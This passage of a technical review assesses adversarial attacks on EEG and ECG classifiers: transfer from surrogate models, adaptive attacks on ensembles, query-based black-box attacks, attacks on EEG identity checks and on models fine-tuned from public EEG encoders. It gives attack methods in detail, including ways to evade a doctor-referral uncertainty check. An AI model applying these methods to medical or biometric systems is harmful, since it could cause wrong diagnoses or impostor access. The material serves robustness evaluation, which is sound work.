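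Shao and colleagues did not run the boundary attack on the defended networks. They reasoned that it keeps searching until the label is wrong, so accuracy would always be zero. It would be more useful to check whether the smallest successful perturbation fits within the budget. The transferred version of the attack is not informative, because Jacobian regularisation scored almost as well as the best defence.

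Two other details weaken the results. Shao and colleagues varied ε from 5 to 25, in the units of the recording, and accuracy fell at first and then levelled off. But PGD took 20 steps of size 1, so it could not move any sample by more than 20, even when ε was 25. Shao and colleagues also duplicated recordings from two rare classes before splitting the data, so the training and test sets may contain copies of the same recording.

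For distillation, Shao and colleagues argue that dividing the raw scores by a large temperature shrinks the gradients and makes attacks harder. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so smaller gradients matter only if they are rounded to zero. Using the margin loss or rescaling the scores would then solve the problem. This problem doesn't arise at a temperature of 1, the default in these experiments. The direct attacks on adversarial distillation are therefore reasonable evidence, although more steps and restarts could lower the measured accuracy.

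### Ensembles that look at different features

Adversarial examples often transfer between networks that have learned similar features. In *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2022) tried two methods of preventing this in ensembles that average the output probabilities of three networks. One method, decorrelation, penalises a network if a linear formula can predict its features from those of another. The other, Fourier partitioning, gives the full signal to the first network and different frequency bands to the second and third.

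On the PhysioNet 2017 data, PGD at ε = 50 reduced accuracy to 10.9% for an ordinary ensemble, 54.5% for an ensemble with both methods and 58.2% for an adversarially trained one. At ε = 100, accuracy fell to 4.1%, 36.3% and 15.0% respectively.

However, Wiedeman and Wang computed every perturbation on the first network alone. The results therefore measure how well an attack on one network transfers to the average of all three. Even the ordinary ensemble looked robust when the perturbation was small. It kept 74.9% accuracy under SAP at ε = 10, although in the original SAP study the attack fooled a single network 74% of the time at the same ε.

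An adaptive attack includes all three networks. If $H_k$ is the filter in front of network $k$ and $p_{k,t}$ is the probability that this network gives to a chosen wrong class $t$, the attacker can solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\log p_{k,t}\big(H_k(X+\delta)\big).$$

The filters are linear, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through them. Partitioning might help the attacker, because if the two bands don't overlap, a change in one band affects only one of the filtered networks. The attacker can then work on the networks separately, although both changes have to fit within the same perturbation budget.

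The attack can fool the ensemble by fooling only some of its networks. Suppose the first of three networks is certain of the wrong class, and the other two each give 60% to the right class and 20% to the wrong one. The average is 40% for the right class and 47% for the wrong one, so the ensemble picks the wrong class.

Wiedeman and Wang also propose measuring uncertainty by how much the networks disagree and sending uncertain cases to a doctor, which works like a detector. The objective above pushes all three networks towards the same wrong answer, so it tends to reduce their disagreement. Only an attack that does this would show how many wrong diagnoses reach the patient without a doctor's review.

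### What the published attacks knew about the defence

| Defence | Attacks | Did the attack know the defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three EEG detectors (Chen and Wu) | FGSM, PGD, CW, transferred FGSM | No, it targeted only the classifier | AUC 55.5–99.8% for white-box attacks, 46.0–86.6% for transferred FGSM |
| ECG-ATK-GAN (Hossain and colleagues) | FGSM, basic iterative method, PGD, CW, boundary attack, HopSkipJump | Unclear, the attacked signals may predate the final model | 96% of MIT-BIH heartbeats correct under PGD, 44% under HopSkipJump |
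| CPR (Jia and Liao) | SAP | Not stated | F1 score falls from 0.793 to 0.632 |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation (Ma and Liang) | PGD, SAP | It used the defended model's gradients but was not tailored | Over 71% accuracy for the MIT-BIH convolutional network under PGD at ε = 0.1 |
| Adversarial distillation (Shao and colleagues) | SAP, PGD, boundary attack | As above for SAP and PGD; the boundary attack was only transferred | 82.7% accuracy under direct SAP, 81.2% under direct PGD |
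| Decorrelated and partitioned ensemble (Wiedeman and Wang) | PGD, SAP | It knew only one of the three networks | 54.5% accuracy under PGD at ε = 50 |

None of these six studies reports an attack designed around the defence. Without such tests the defences remain unproven, though this does not show that they fail. The evidence is strongest for the two training-based ECG methods, because gradient attacks were run directly on the finished networks, which have no random or non-differentiable step. Six papers are too few to show how common adaptive attacks are in EEG and ECG research, and none deals with electromyography (EMG), the recording of muscle activity.

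In recent papers, "adaptive" can have another meaning. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026), for example, describes adaptive attacks on systems that identify people by their EEG. These attacks learn to alter stolen recordings without any knowledge of the system.

*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) is a closer example, although it tested compression, which is meant to make EEG networks smaller and faster. Quantisation, one form of compression, stores each of a network's numbers in only eight bits, and this rounding could mask gradients. Rehman and Shafique therefore simulated the rounding with operations that let gradients through, much as BPDA does, and ran PGD with 20 steps and five restarts.

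On four-class motor imagery, attacks at ε = 0.005 on standardised signals left EEGNet with 22.8% accuracy without compression and 22.6% with quantisation. Perturbations computed on the uncompressed network left the quantised one with 22.8%, so the direct attack was at least as strong as the transferred one, which is evidence against gradient masking. Rehman and Shafique also ran attacked trials through the real compressed network on a small embedded computer, and its predictions matched the simulation's for about 98% of them.

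Clean accuracy has to accompany such results. For example, with 70% of its weights removed, EEGNet scored 24.0% under PGD, slightly more than the uncompressed version, but its clean accuracy was only 26.0%, about the same as guessing among four classes.

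## Transfer attacks and what makes them weak or strong

Several of the EEG and ECG studies above computed perturbations on one network (the surrogate) and tested them on another (the victim). High accuracy under such a transfer attack may mean that the victim is robust or that the surrogate was a poor choice, and the accuracy figure alone does not show which.

### Why a perturbation works on a second network

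Let $g_v$ be the gradient of the victim's loss at a trial, and $g_s$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same trial. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the victim's loss by about $\sum_i g_{v,i}\,\delta_i$. An attacker who runs FGSM on the surrogate chooses $\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$, so the effect on the victim is

$$\Delta\mathcal L_v\;\approx\;\varepsilon\sum_i g_{v,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i}).$$

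With white-box access, the attacker would use the signs of $g_v$ itself and gain $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_{v,i}|$. In a transfer attack, every entry on which the two gradients have the same sign still adds $\varepsilon|g_{v,i}|$, but every entry on which they differ subtracts that amount. If all entries of $g_v$ have the same magnitude and the signs agree on a share $p$ of them, then

$$\frac{\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{transfer}}}{\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{white-box}}}\approx p-(1-p)=2p-1 .$$

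At 50% agreement the gains and losses cancel. At 55% the attack keeps 10% of its white-box strength, and at 75% it keeps half.

A transfer attack with a tenth of the white-box effect can still do a lot of damage. In the linear example from the first section, a white-box perturbation moved the score by 11, and random signs typically moved it by 0.07. A surrogate with 55% sign agreement would move it by 1.1, about 15 times as far as noise of the same size. The damage is proportional to ε to first order, so this attack at ε = 0.05 is about as strong as a white-box attack at ε = 0.005. Rehman and Shafique's direct attacks pushed EEGNet below chance at ε = 0.005.

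Real gradients have entries of very different sizes, and matching the signs of the large ones contributes more to the attack's strength. Suppose a tenth of the victim's gradient entries are ten times as large as the rest. If the surrogate matches 75% of the signs among the large entries and 50% elsewhere, overall agreement is only 52.5%. The simple formula then predicts that the attack keeps 5% of its strength, while the full sum, which weights each entry by its size, gives 26%.

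*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a metric that divides the change in the victim's output under a transferred perturbation by the change under a white-box one. The more common fooling rate is the share of the surrogate's adversarial examples that also fool the victim. It leaves out every trial on which the attack failed against the surrogate, so a rate of 90% could come from nine successful transfers out of ten or from 900 out of 1,000.

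To estimate the fraction kept in another way, an evaluator who owns the victim can find the smaller ε at which a white-box attack leaves the same accuracy as the transfer attack. Dividing this ε by the transfer attack's ε gives a rough value for $2p-1$. The drop in accuracy is a poorer measure, because accuracy falls quickly at small budgets and then levels off.

### From a new random seed to another dataset

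Surrogates can be ordered by how much they share with the victim:

1. the same architecture and training data, with different random starting weights;
2. another architecture trained on the same data;
3. training data from other people who performed the same task with the same equipment;
4. another dataset, perhaps with different electrodes or a different sampling rate.

Sign agreement should fall with each step. Zhang and Wu tested the first two steps in their grey-box experiments, in which the attacker has the victim's training data. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for networks trained and tested on the same person. The P300 data are responses to flashed images, and the feedback data are responses to good or bad feedback. The attack was the one-step method that uses a predicted label instead of the true one, with ε = 0.1 for these two datasets and 0.05 for motor imagery.

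| Data and victim | Clean | White-box | EEGNet surrogate | DeepCNN surrogate | ShallowCNN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, EEGNet | 79.2 | 22.0 | 24.9 | 30.2 | 65.4 |
| P300, DeepCNN | 80.5 | 22.8 | 37.2 | 31.2 | 67.3 |
| P300, ShallowCNN | 76.7 | 24.2 | 61.8 | 58.9 | 33.4 |
| Feedback, EEGNet | 75.1 | 25.2 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 67.0 |
| Feedback, DeepCNN | 71.0 | 35.5 | 56.9 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
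| Feedback, ShallowCNN | 65.9 | 34.5 | 62.8 | 60.6 | 48.6 |
| Imagery, EEGNet | 67.0 | 15.7 | 23.1 | 47.6 | 35.9 |
| Imagery, DeepCNN | 53.2 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| Imagery, ShallowCNN | 75.1 | 17.3 | 61.8 | 56.4 | 23.0 |

Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations reduced accuracy by at most three points. Attacks built on surrogates with the victim's architecture caused between 55% and 95% of the accuracy loss of the white-box attack. With another architecture, the share ranged from 9% to 86%, so an attacker who guesses the architecture wrong may lose almost all of the attack's effect or very little of it.

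The spectrum of the perturbations explains part of this range. On the P300 data, EEGNet's perturbations had most of their energy between 3 and 5 Hz in the first 0.8 seconds. DeepCNN's were somewhat more scattered, and ShallowCNN's covered the whole time-frequency range almost evenly. A perturbation spread over all frequencies has little energy in the narrow band that matters to EEGNet, so most of it adds nothing to the sum in the formula. However, how well a surrogate worked depended on the task. On motor imagery, ShallowCNN was a better surrogate for DeepCNN than a second DeepCNN was.

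Transfer also depends on which model is the surrogate and which is the victim. On motor imagery, perturbations from DeepCNN lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 19 points, while those from EEGNet lowered DeepCNN's by fewer than three. The formula is consistent with this asymmetry because it weights each sign by the size of the victim's gradient, not the surrogate's.

When Zhang and Wu trained the networks on data from eight people and attacked them on data from the ninth, architecture mattered less. On motor imagery, surrogates with a different design caused 54% to 81% of the white-box accuracy loss, compared with 9% to 64% in the table. These networks had ten times as many training trials, so what each one learned may have depended less on chance. They were also less accurate before the attack, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

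### When the transferred attack looks stronger

In some of the cross-person experiments, transferred perturbations lowered accuracy more than white-box ones. On the feedback data, EEGNet classified 39.0% of trials correctly under a white-box attack and 32.6% under perturbations transferred from DeepCNN. The labels are a simpler explanation here than gradient masking, which can also produce such a result.

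Zhang and Wu's white-box attack pushes each trial away from the label the victim model predicts. With only two classes, a successful attack therefore corrects any wrong prediction. On the same data, DeepCNN scored 67.19% on clean trials and 32.81% under attack, and ShallowCNN scored 67.54% and 32.46%. Each pair adds up to 100%, as it would if the attack had reversed every prediction. Almost all the remaining accuracy would then come from trials the attack had corrected.

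A surrogate misclassifies different trials from the victim. If the surrogate correctly labels a trial that the victim misclassifies, the transferred perturbation pushes the trial further towards the wrong class, and the victim stays wrong. An evaluator has the true labels and can avoid the problems caused by using predicted labels by using the true ones in the attack and counting any trial the victim misclassified before the attack as misclassified afterwards.

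### Training a surrogate on the victim's answers

For their black-box experiments, Zhang and Wu trained the victim on most of the people in each dataset and gave the attacker the recordings of the remaining one or two. The attack has five steps:

1. Ask the victim to label the attacker's own trials.
2. Train a surrogate on these labels.
3. Move every trial by 0.5 along the sign of the surrogate's gradient and ask the victim to label the results.
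4. Add the new signals to the training set, retrain the surrogate, and repeat step 3 once.
5. Compute the perturbations on the final surrogate.

The training set doubles each round, so the 1,152 imagery trials from two people would require 4,608 queries. On motor imagery, an EEGNet surrogate reduced the balanced accuracy of an EEGNet victim from 55.7% to 23.4%. DeepCNN scored 51.9% on clean trials, and none of the three surrogates reduced that below 43.5%.

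This is evidence about surrogates trained on other people's recordings, but it does not isolate the effect of those recordings, because the surrogate also learned from the victim model's outputs. An attacker with the same recordings and their true labels, but no ability to query the victim model, might do worse.

Jiang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tried to make each query more useful. Their method takes two trials with different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them, using the attacker's surrogate model to check which side of the decision boundary each midpoint is on. It then takes a step at right angles to the line between the two trials, to keep the synthetic signals from clustering, and queries the victim model only with the final signal. The synthetic signals need not resemble real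 EEG, because the victim model returns a label for any input.

The table shows the balanced accuracy (%) of EEGNet victims under this attack, averaged over every way of dividing the people between victim and attacker.

| Data | Clean | Random noise | EEGNet surrogate | DeepCNN surrogate | ShallowCNN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 42.4 | 39.8 | 64.9 |
| Feedback | 72.9 | 72.7 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 71.1 |
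| Motor imagery | 60.7 | 59.4 | 35.3 | 46.5 | 43.7 |

ShallowCNN was again a poor surrogate on the P300 and feedback data. A tester who used only ShallowCNN on the feedback data would have seen a drop of less than two points and might have concluded that EEGNet was robust.

Jiang and colleagues also compared their method with the older one at a fixed number of queries. After 400 labelled trials and 400 synthetic ones, attacks using a DeepCNN surrogate reduced EEGNet's overall accuracy on the P300 data to 41.4% with their method and 54.6% with the older one. They highlight this 13-point improvement. Balanced accuracy was 50.8% with their method and 55.6% with the older one, a difference of less than five points. The P300 data contain many more non-targets than targets, so overall accuracy mostly reflects errors on non-targets.

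With an EEGNet surrogate on the same data, the new method needed about 3,000 queries to match what the older one achieved with 6,200. Each P300 trial lasts one second, so 3,000 queries would take 50 minutes if a device accepted consecutive trials in real time. The speed of an EEG system therefore offers little protection against someone who owns a copy of the system.

Neither study trained a surrogate on another dataset. One obstacle is that datasets differ in format. Zhang and Wu's P300 trials have 32 channels sampled at 256 Hz, and their feedback trials have 56 channels sampled at 200 Hz. An attacker can put a resampling and channel-selection step in front of the surrogate and compute gradients through it. However, channels that the surrogate does not use have zero gradient, so FGSM leaves them unchanged. If those channels carry half of the total size of the victim's gradient, the attack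 can keep at most half of its white-box strength.

### Attacking an EEG identification system

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, Tapal and Bagley (September 2026) attacked a system that uses EEG to check a person's identity. The system stores an average covariance pattern for each enrolled person and accepts a recording that is similar enough to the claimed person's pattern. The attacker alters a recording of somebody else.

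Their main attacker sees only whether the system accepts or rejects each attempt. It chooses among eight kinds of change, such as adding noise, mixing channels or blending in another recording. At attempt $t$ it picks the change $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average reward so far and $N_a$ the number of times the attacker has tried this change. The second term makes it return to changes that it has rarely used. The reward is 0.7 for being accepted plus up to 0.3 for keeping the change small.

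Tapal and Bagley compared this attacker with two neural networks that generate perturbations. Like the attacker, one network learns only from the system's acceptances and rejections. The other trains a surrogate model on the enrolment data to approximate the system's similarity score, then uses the surrogate's gradients. The table gives the percentage of impostor recordings that the system accepted when its designers set the threshold to reject about 10% of genuine recordings.

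| Recordings | No attack | Choice among eight changes | Generator with feedback only | Generator with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashed images, Zhang dataset | 10.3 | 13.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Flashed images, Won dataset | 11.1 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rest, four sets | 81.2–89.6 | 76.0–85.7 | 79.8–88.9 | 80.2–88.3 |
| Motor imagery, Cho dataset | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Motor imagery, Lee dataset | 7.4 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |

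In the resting-state tests, the system accepted more than 80% of unaltered impostor recordings, and each attack slightly reduced that figure. Tapal and Bagley rightly treat this as a failure of resting-state identification rather than a success of the attacks. Without the "no attack" column, the results would look like those of a very effective attack.

The surrogate-based generator did worse than no attack on six of the eight sets of recordings, although its designer had more information than the other attackers. But the ranking of the attackers depended on the victim, so this result does not show that surrogates are useless here. When Tapal and Bagley replaced the similarity rule with a linear support vector machine, both generators got 19% to 20% of the flashed-image recordings accepted, while the attack that chose among eight changes got only about 1% accepted.

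Success rates also varied widely between people, which averages don't show. The surrogate-based attack on the Lee dataset had a median success rate of 1.5%, but the rate was above 13% for six of the 20 people and reached 62% for one of them.

Resting-state systems in the study accepted 45.9% of altered recordings from people doing a completely different task, but they accepted unaltered recordings slightly more often. The attacker's changes therefore contributed nothing to this result, which could easily be mistaken for transfer between datasets.

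### Chance, training time and averaging

The evidence on what else affects transfer comes from images. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured the effect of chance by training one surrogate and 100 victims that differed only in their random starting weights. They used the surrogate to make 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, then measured the share of victims that each example fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 0.18 across all examples, but only 0.02 among examples made from the same image.

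In Katzir and Elovici's experiments, whether an attack transferred depended far more on the image than on the particular perturbation. If the same holds for EEG, adding test trials will improve an estimate of transfer more than adding perturbations per trial. Their adversarial examples lay very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, so perturbations that use the full budget may transfer more reliably.

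Training the surrogate for too long can weaken the attack. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, saved a network after every epoch of training on CIFAR-10. Its validation loss was lowest between epochs 80 and 89, but attacks transferred best from versions saved between about epochs 20 and 40. A 20-step attack from the fully trained ResNet-18 reduced another ResNet-18's accuracy to 22.4%, while the same attack from an undertrained version reduced it to 2.2%. Against GoogLeNet, the accuracies were 35.4% and 5.6%.

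The gain was usually much smaller on the larger ImageNet collection, and for one surrogate architecture full training sometimes worked slightly better. Miller and Vosoughi think that an undertrained network has a smoother loss, with fewer peaks that the victim's loss lacks. Zhang and Wu kept the version of each EEG surrogate that early stopping selected. A tester can also save earlier versions with almost no extra effort and try them all.

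Momentum deals with the same problem by averaging gradients along the attack's path. With $\mu$ as a decay factor, the attacker keeps a running sum

$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+\frac{\nabla_X\mathcal L(f_s(X_t),y)}{\|\nabla_X\mathcal L(f_s(X_t),y)\|_1}$$

and takes each step along the sign of $m_{t+1}$ instead of the latest gradient. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 transfer attacks under common settings. The table shows the percentage of images misclassified when ResNet-50 was the surrogate and ε was 16/255.

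| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |

Taking ten steps doubled the success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on the other two undefended networks, because the extra steps fitted the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that those networks did not share. A strong white-box attack does not always transfer well, so a tester should try one-step, many-step and momentum versions.

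An ensemble of surrogates averages over networks instead of steps. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this improved transfer at a higher computing cost. A simple model shows how much one might gain. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part that all networks share and an independent part of its own, both with normally distributed entries. Let $r$ be the correlation between the gradients of any two networks. The average gradient of $K$ surrogates then keeps the fraction

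$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\,r+(1-r)/K\,}}$$

of white-box strength. For $r=0.1$, one surrogate keeps 10% and ten surrogates keep 23%. No number of surrogates can keep more than $\sqrt r$, or 32%, because averaging cannot recover the part of the gradient that belongs to the victim alone.

### Surrogates with a defence of their own

Most transfer tests use an undefended surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examined the effect of this choice with nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the attacks removed on average. The defended surrogate was the defended model with median robustness.

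| Dataset and surrogate | Undefended victims | Defended victims |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, defended | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Transfer attacks worked best when the surrogate and victim were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack from an undefended surrogate lowered defended victims' accuracy by 4.6 points, while the strongest from a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.2. Testing only with undefended surrogates would have understated the damage by a factor of 3.7. The defended surrogate's robustness made little difference. If this result carries over from images to EEG, a tester could attack an adversarially trained EEG network using almost any adversarially trained surrogate.

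Shao and colleagues tested defended ECG networks with transfer attacks generated on an undefended network. Attacks generated on a defended surrogate might have narrowed the gap between the transfer and direct attack results.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that attacks transferred poorly between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, even though the two share an architecture. At ε = 4/255, perturbations made on the ordinary model fooled the adversarially trained model on 0.4% of images, while direct PGD fooled it on 32.2%. Perturbations made on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%.

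The tests also covered cleaning steps based on filtering, compression and diffusion models. Perturbations computed through one diffusion-based cleaning step fooled systems with other cleaning steps on 80.4% of images on average. All the systems used the same undefended classifier, which the attacker already had. The same would be true of an EEG device with a public classifier and a secret filter, so keeping the filter secret may add little protection.

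### How a permissive test overstates transfer

A transfer attack can appear to succeed without shared gradients if a large perturbation damages the signal so badly that any classifier fails. Wang, Zheng and colleagues criticise the common practice of allowing ε = 16/255 and counting any wrong label as a success. Under these rules, the best of seven attacks generated on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other undefended networks on 71.9% of images. At 4/255, the same attack succeeded on 14.3%. When success required a particular wrong label, its rate at 16/255 was 11.7%.

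The choice of surrogate alone could change the conclusion. Under the permissive rules, plain PGD succeeded on 6.2% of images when the surrogate was the ordinary ResNet-50 and on 78.5% when it was an adversarially trained transformer.

Attack success rates are also inflated when they include mistakes the victim model makes without an attack. In the comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of images under each of the three attacks in the table above. This consistency suggests that the network already misclassified many of those images before the attack, and the success rate in that comparison does not exclude them. The problem is worse for EEG because clean accuracy is often low. Zhang and Wu's EEGNet scored 45.0% on imagery trials from new people, so 55% of its answers would count as successful attacks without any change to the signal.

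Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend using a small perturbation budget and testing only on inputs that every network involved classifies correctly. To compare victims of different robustness, they divide the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same victim. Perturbations from one adversarially trained transformer fooled another on 13.6% of images. Direct PGD fooled that second network on only 42.0%, so the transferred attack succeeded about a third as often as the direct one.

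Random noise with the same ε is a useful extra control for EEG. It barely reduced the accuracy of Zhang and Wu's three networks, so the losses in their tables come from the direction of the perturbation. But on averaged trials, noise alone reduced the balanced accuracy of xDAWN+RG, a traditional P300 classifier that uses spatial filters and covariance matrices, from 89.3% to 77.8%. Perturbations from ShallowCNN reduced it to 69.6%, and those from DeepCNN reduced it to 55.0%. More than half of the apparent transfer from ShallowCNN could therefore be ordinary sensitivity to noise.

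### The dispute over transfer-only testing

Some researchers consider transfer the most important kind of attack to test. Fenaux and colleagues argue that white-box attacks on deployed systems are unrealistic because companies guard their models' parameters closely, and that query limits can stop most black-box attacks. A transfer attacker contacts the victim model only once, to deliver the finished input, so query limits don't stop the attack.

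Katzir and Elovici think that researchers exaggerate the danger of transfer attacks. They argue that an attacker trying to get past an airport's face recognition cannot accept a 20% chance of failure, and has no practical way to know whether a particular example will work without the target model's weights. This argument applies to EEG attacks that allow only one attempt, such as an identity check. It is weaker for an EEG-controlled speller or wheelchair, where the attacker can alter hundreds of trials and does harm even if many of the perturbations fail.

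The argument for testing only with transfer attacks depends on the network's weights staying secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if it is easy to replace and hard to extract. Weights are hard to replace, and Jiang and colleagues' surrogates show that the victim's outputs can reveal enough to attack it. Secrecy would also protect less if the EEG network were built on a published encoder, since the attacker would then start with some of the victim's weights.

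Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much a defender gains by hiding whether its model is defended. They treated this as a game in which the defender chooses a defended or undefended model and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate. Revealing the defender's choice lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, and had no effect in the other seven. Hiding whether a model has a defence therefore protected it very little in these experiments. The game does not cover hiding the model's weights.

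Even a tester who accepts the need for secrecy faces a problem of measurement. The derivation at the start of this section splits the effect of a transfer attack into two factors:

$$\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{transfer}}\;\approx\;\underbrace{\Delta\mathcal L_{\text{white-box}}}_{\text{sensitivity of the victim}}\times\underbrace{(2p-1)}_{\text{agreement with the surrogate}} .$$

A transfer test measures only the product of the victim's sensitivity to a white-box attack and the fraction of that attack's strength that the surrogate's attack keeps. Suppose a white-box attack raises one victim's loss by 10 and another's by 2, and the surrogate's attack keeps 10% of that strength on the first and 50% on the second. The transferred perturbation then raises both losses by 1, so the two victims look equally robust. But an attacker who obtained the weights or found a better surrogate could do five times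 as much damage to the first victim as to the second.

A defence can therefore improve its transfer score just by making its gradients unlike those of the surrogate. The designer may do this by accident, for example by choosing an unusual architecture. The effect can be large. In Zhang and Wu's experiments on the P300 data, an undefended EEGNet kept 30.2% accuracy when the surrogate was DeepCNN and 65.4% when it was ShallowCNN.

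Transfer results are still worth reporting if the paper also describes the surrogate, its training data and its defence, and includes a white-box result at the same ε. The joint score should include both the transfer and the white-box attacks.

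## Transfer from published EEG encoders to private models

The attackers in Jiang and colleagues' experiments had to query the victim model hundreds or thousands of times to train a surrogate. A published foundation encoder may make those queries unnecessary. Such encoders are pre-trained on large EEG collections and released for others to build on, so an attacker can download the weights from which many private models started. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) tested how much damage an attacker can do with these weights without ever seeing or querying the finished model.

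### What stays secret

An encoder turns each trial into a list of numbers called features, and an added part called the head turns the features into a label. Developers usually train the combination in one of two ways:

- **Linear probing** freezes the encoder's weights and trains only a linear head.
- **Full fine-tuning** trains the head and also updates all the encoder's weights.

A linear-probing victim contains an exact copy of the public encoder, so the head is the only part the attacker doesn't know. The head can be small. For a two-class task, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave the LaBraM encoder a head with 201 parameters, compared with 5.8 million in the encoder. Fine-tuning also changes the victim's copy of the encoder in ways the attacker doesn't know.

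A real model may also have only some of its encoder's blocks frozen. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* (2026) reports that validation results were best with ten blocks frozen in LaBraM and none in CBraMod, another encoder.

The attacker in Cong and colleagues' study has the public encoder and 20 labelled reference trials per class from the same task, which the victim model did not train on. The attacker also knows the true label of each trial under attack.

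### A stand-in for the missing head

Without the head, the attacker has no classification loss to increase. SW-ProxyCE, the attack that Cong and colleagues propose, builds one from the reference trials:

1. Pass the reference trials through the encoder and average the features within each class. Call the average for class $c$ its prototype, $p_c$.
2. Compute the cosine similarity $s_c$ between each prototype and the features of the trial under attack.
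3. Treat the similarities as class scores and compute the cross-entropy loss,
$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_c e^{s_c}} .$$
4. Take one FGSM step that increases this loss, with the gradient computed through the encoder.

Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with four classes this stand-in never gives the true class a probability above 71%. Its gradient therefore can't vanish through overconfidence.

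The prototypes are unreliable if the features vary strongly for reasons unrelated to the class. To reduce this problem, the attack rescales the features before step 1. It subtracts the class average from each reference trial's features, finds the directions in which the remainders vary, and measures the variance $\lambda_j$ along each. Dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ would make the variance equal in all these directions, much as Euclidean alignment does for EEG channels.

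However, 80 reference trials from four classes span at most 76 such directions, and many of the smaller variances will be poor estimates. The attack therefore pulls each variance towards their average $\bar\lambda$:

$$\tilde\lambda_j=(1-\rho)\lambda_j+\rho\bar\lambda,\qquad \rho=0.4 .$$

If the average variance is 1 and two directions have estimated variances of 9 and 0.01, ordinary rescaling would enlarge the second direction 30 times as much as the first. With this adjustment, known as shrinkage, the ratio falls to about 4.

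### How much accuracy the victims lost

Cong and colleagues used dataset 2a of BCI Competition IV (four-class motor imagery), SEED (three emotions) and CHB-MIT (seizure or no seizure). They built victim models on LaBraM, Neuro-GPT and CBraMod, with linear probing and with full fine-tuning. They tested each kind of victim both on people left out of training and on people whose other trials it had trained on, giving 36 configurations. They limited perturbations to ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, on model inputs with each channel standardised.

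*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the comparison attacks, which pushes the features away from their original values without using class information. Averaged over all 36 configurations, SW-ProxyCE lowered balanced accuracy by 22.9 points, from 60.4% to 37.5%. The task-agnostic attack lowered it by 5.9 points and Gaussian noise by 1.6.

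Victim models that used linear probing lost 31.8 points on average, and fine-tuned ones lost 14.0. The table gives mean balanced accuracy in per cent, with nine configurations in each row.

| Victim and test | Clean | Gaussian noise | Task-agnostic attack | SW-ProxyCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing, new person | 51.2 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 24.2 |
| Linear probing, same person | 63.4 | 60.4 | 53.8 | 26.8 |
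| Full fine-tuning, new person | 56.5 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 47.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, same person | 70.5 | 68.5 | 62.4 | 51.4 |

The larger losses in the same-person tests may partly reflect better reference trials. In those tests, the attacker has labelled recordings of the person under attack, which is a strong assumption. In the new-person tests, the reference trials come from other people.

Individual results varied widely. In same-person tests, the fine-tuned LaBraM fell from 49.8% to 4.6% on motor imagery, while the fine-tuned CBraMod fell only from 81.8% to 77.4% on seizures. On SEED, the fine-tuned LaBraM fell from 86.0% to 44.9%. Knowing the classes added little there, since the task-agnostic attack reduced it to 46.5%. Noise alone reduced it to 71.2%.

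The largest drop among the 36 configurations was in seizure detection with a frozen Neuro-GPT, where performance on new people fell from 65.4% to 7.2%. That model needed a learned adapter to convert the dataset's channels. Cong and colleagues do not say whether the attacker used the victim's adapter. If the attacker did, they had a part of the model that a real developer might keep private.

Four other configurations used MIRepNet, an encoder pre-trained only for motor imagery, and lost between 44.1 and 59.9 points. Cong and colleagues suggest that specialised pre-training preserves more of the structure the task needs. The preprocessing may also have helped the attacker, because it interpolates 22 electrodes to 45 channels before standardisation. An attacker who can change all 45 channels independently can produce signals that no change at the 22 electrodes could cause.

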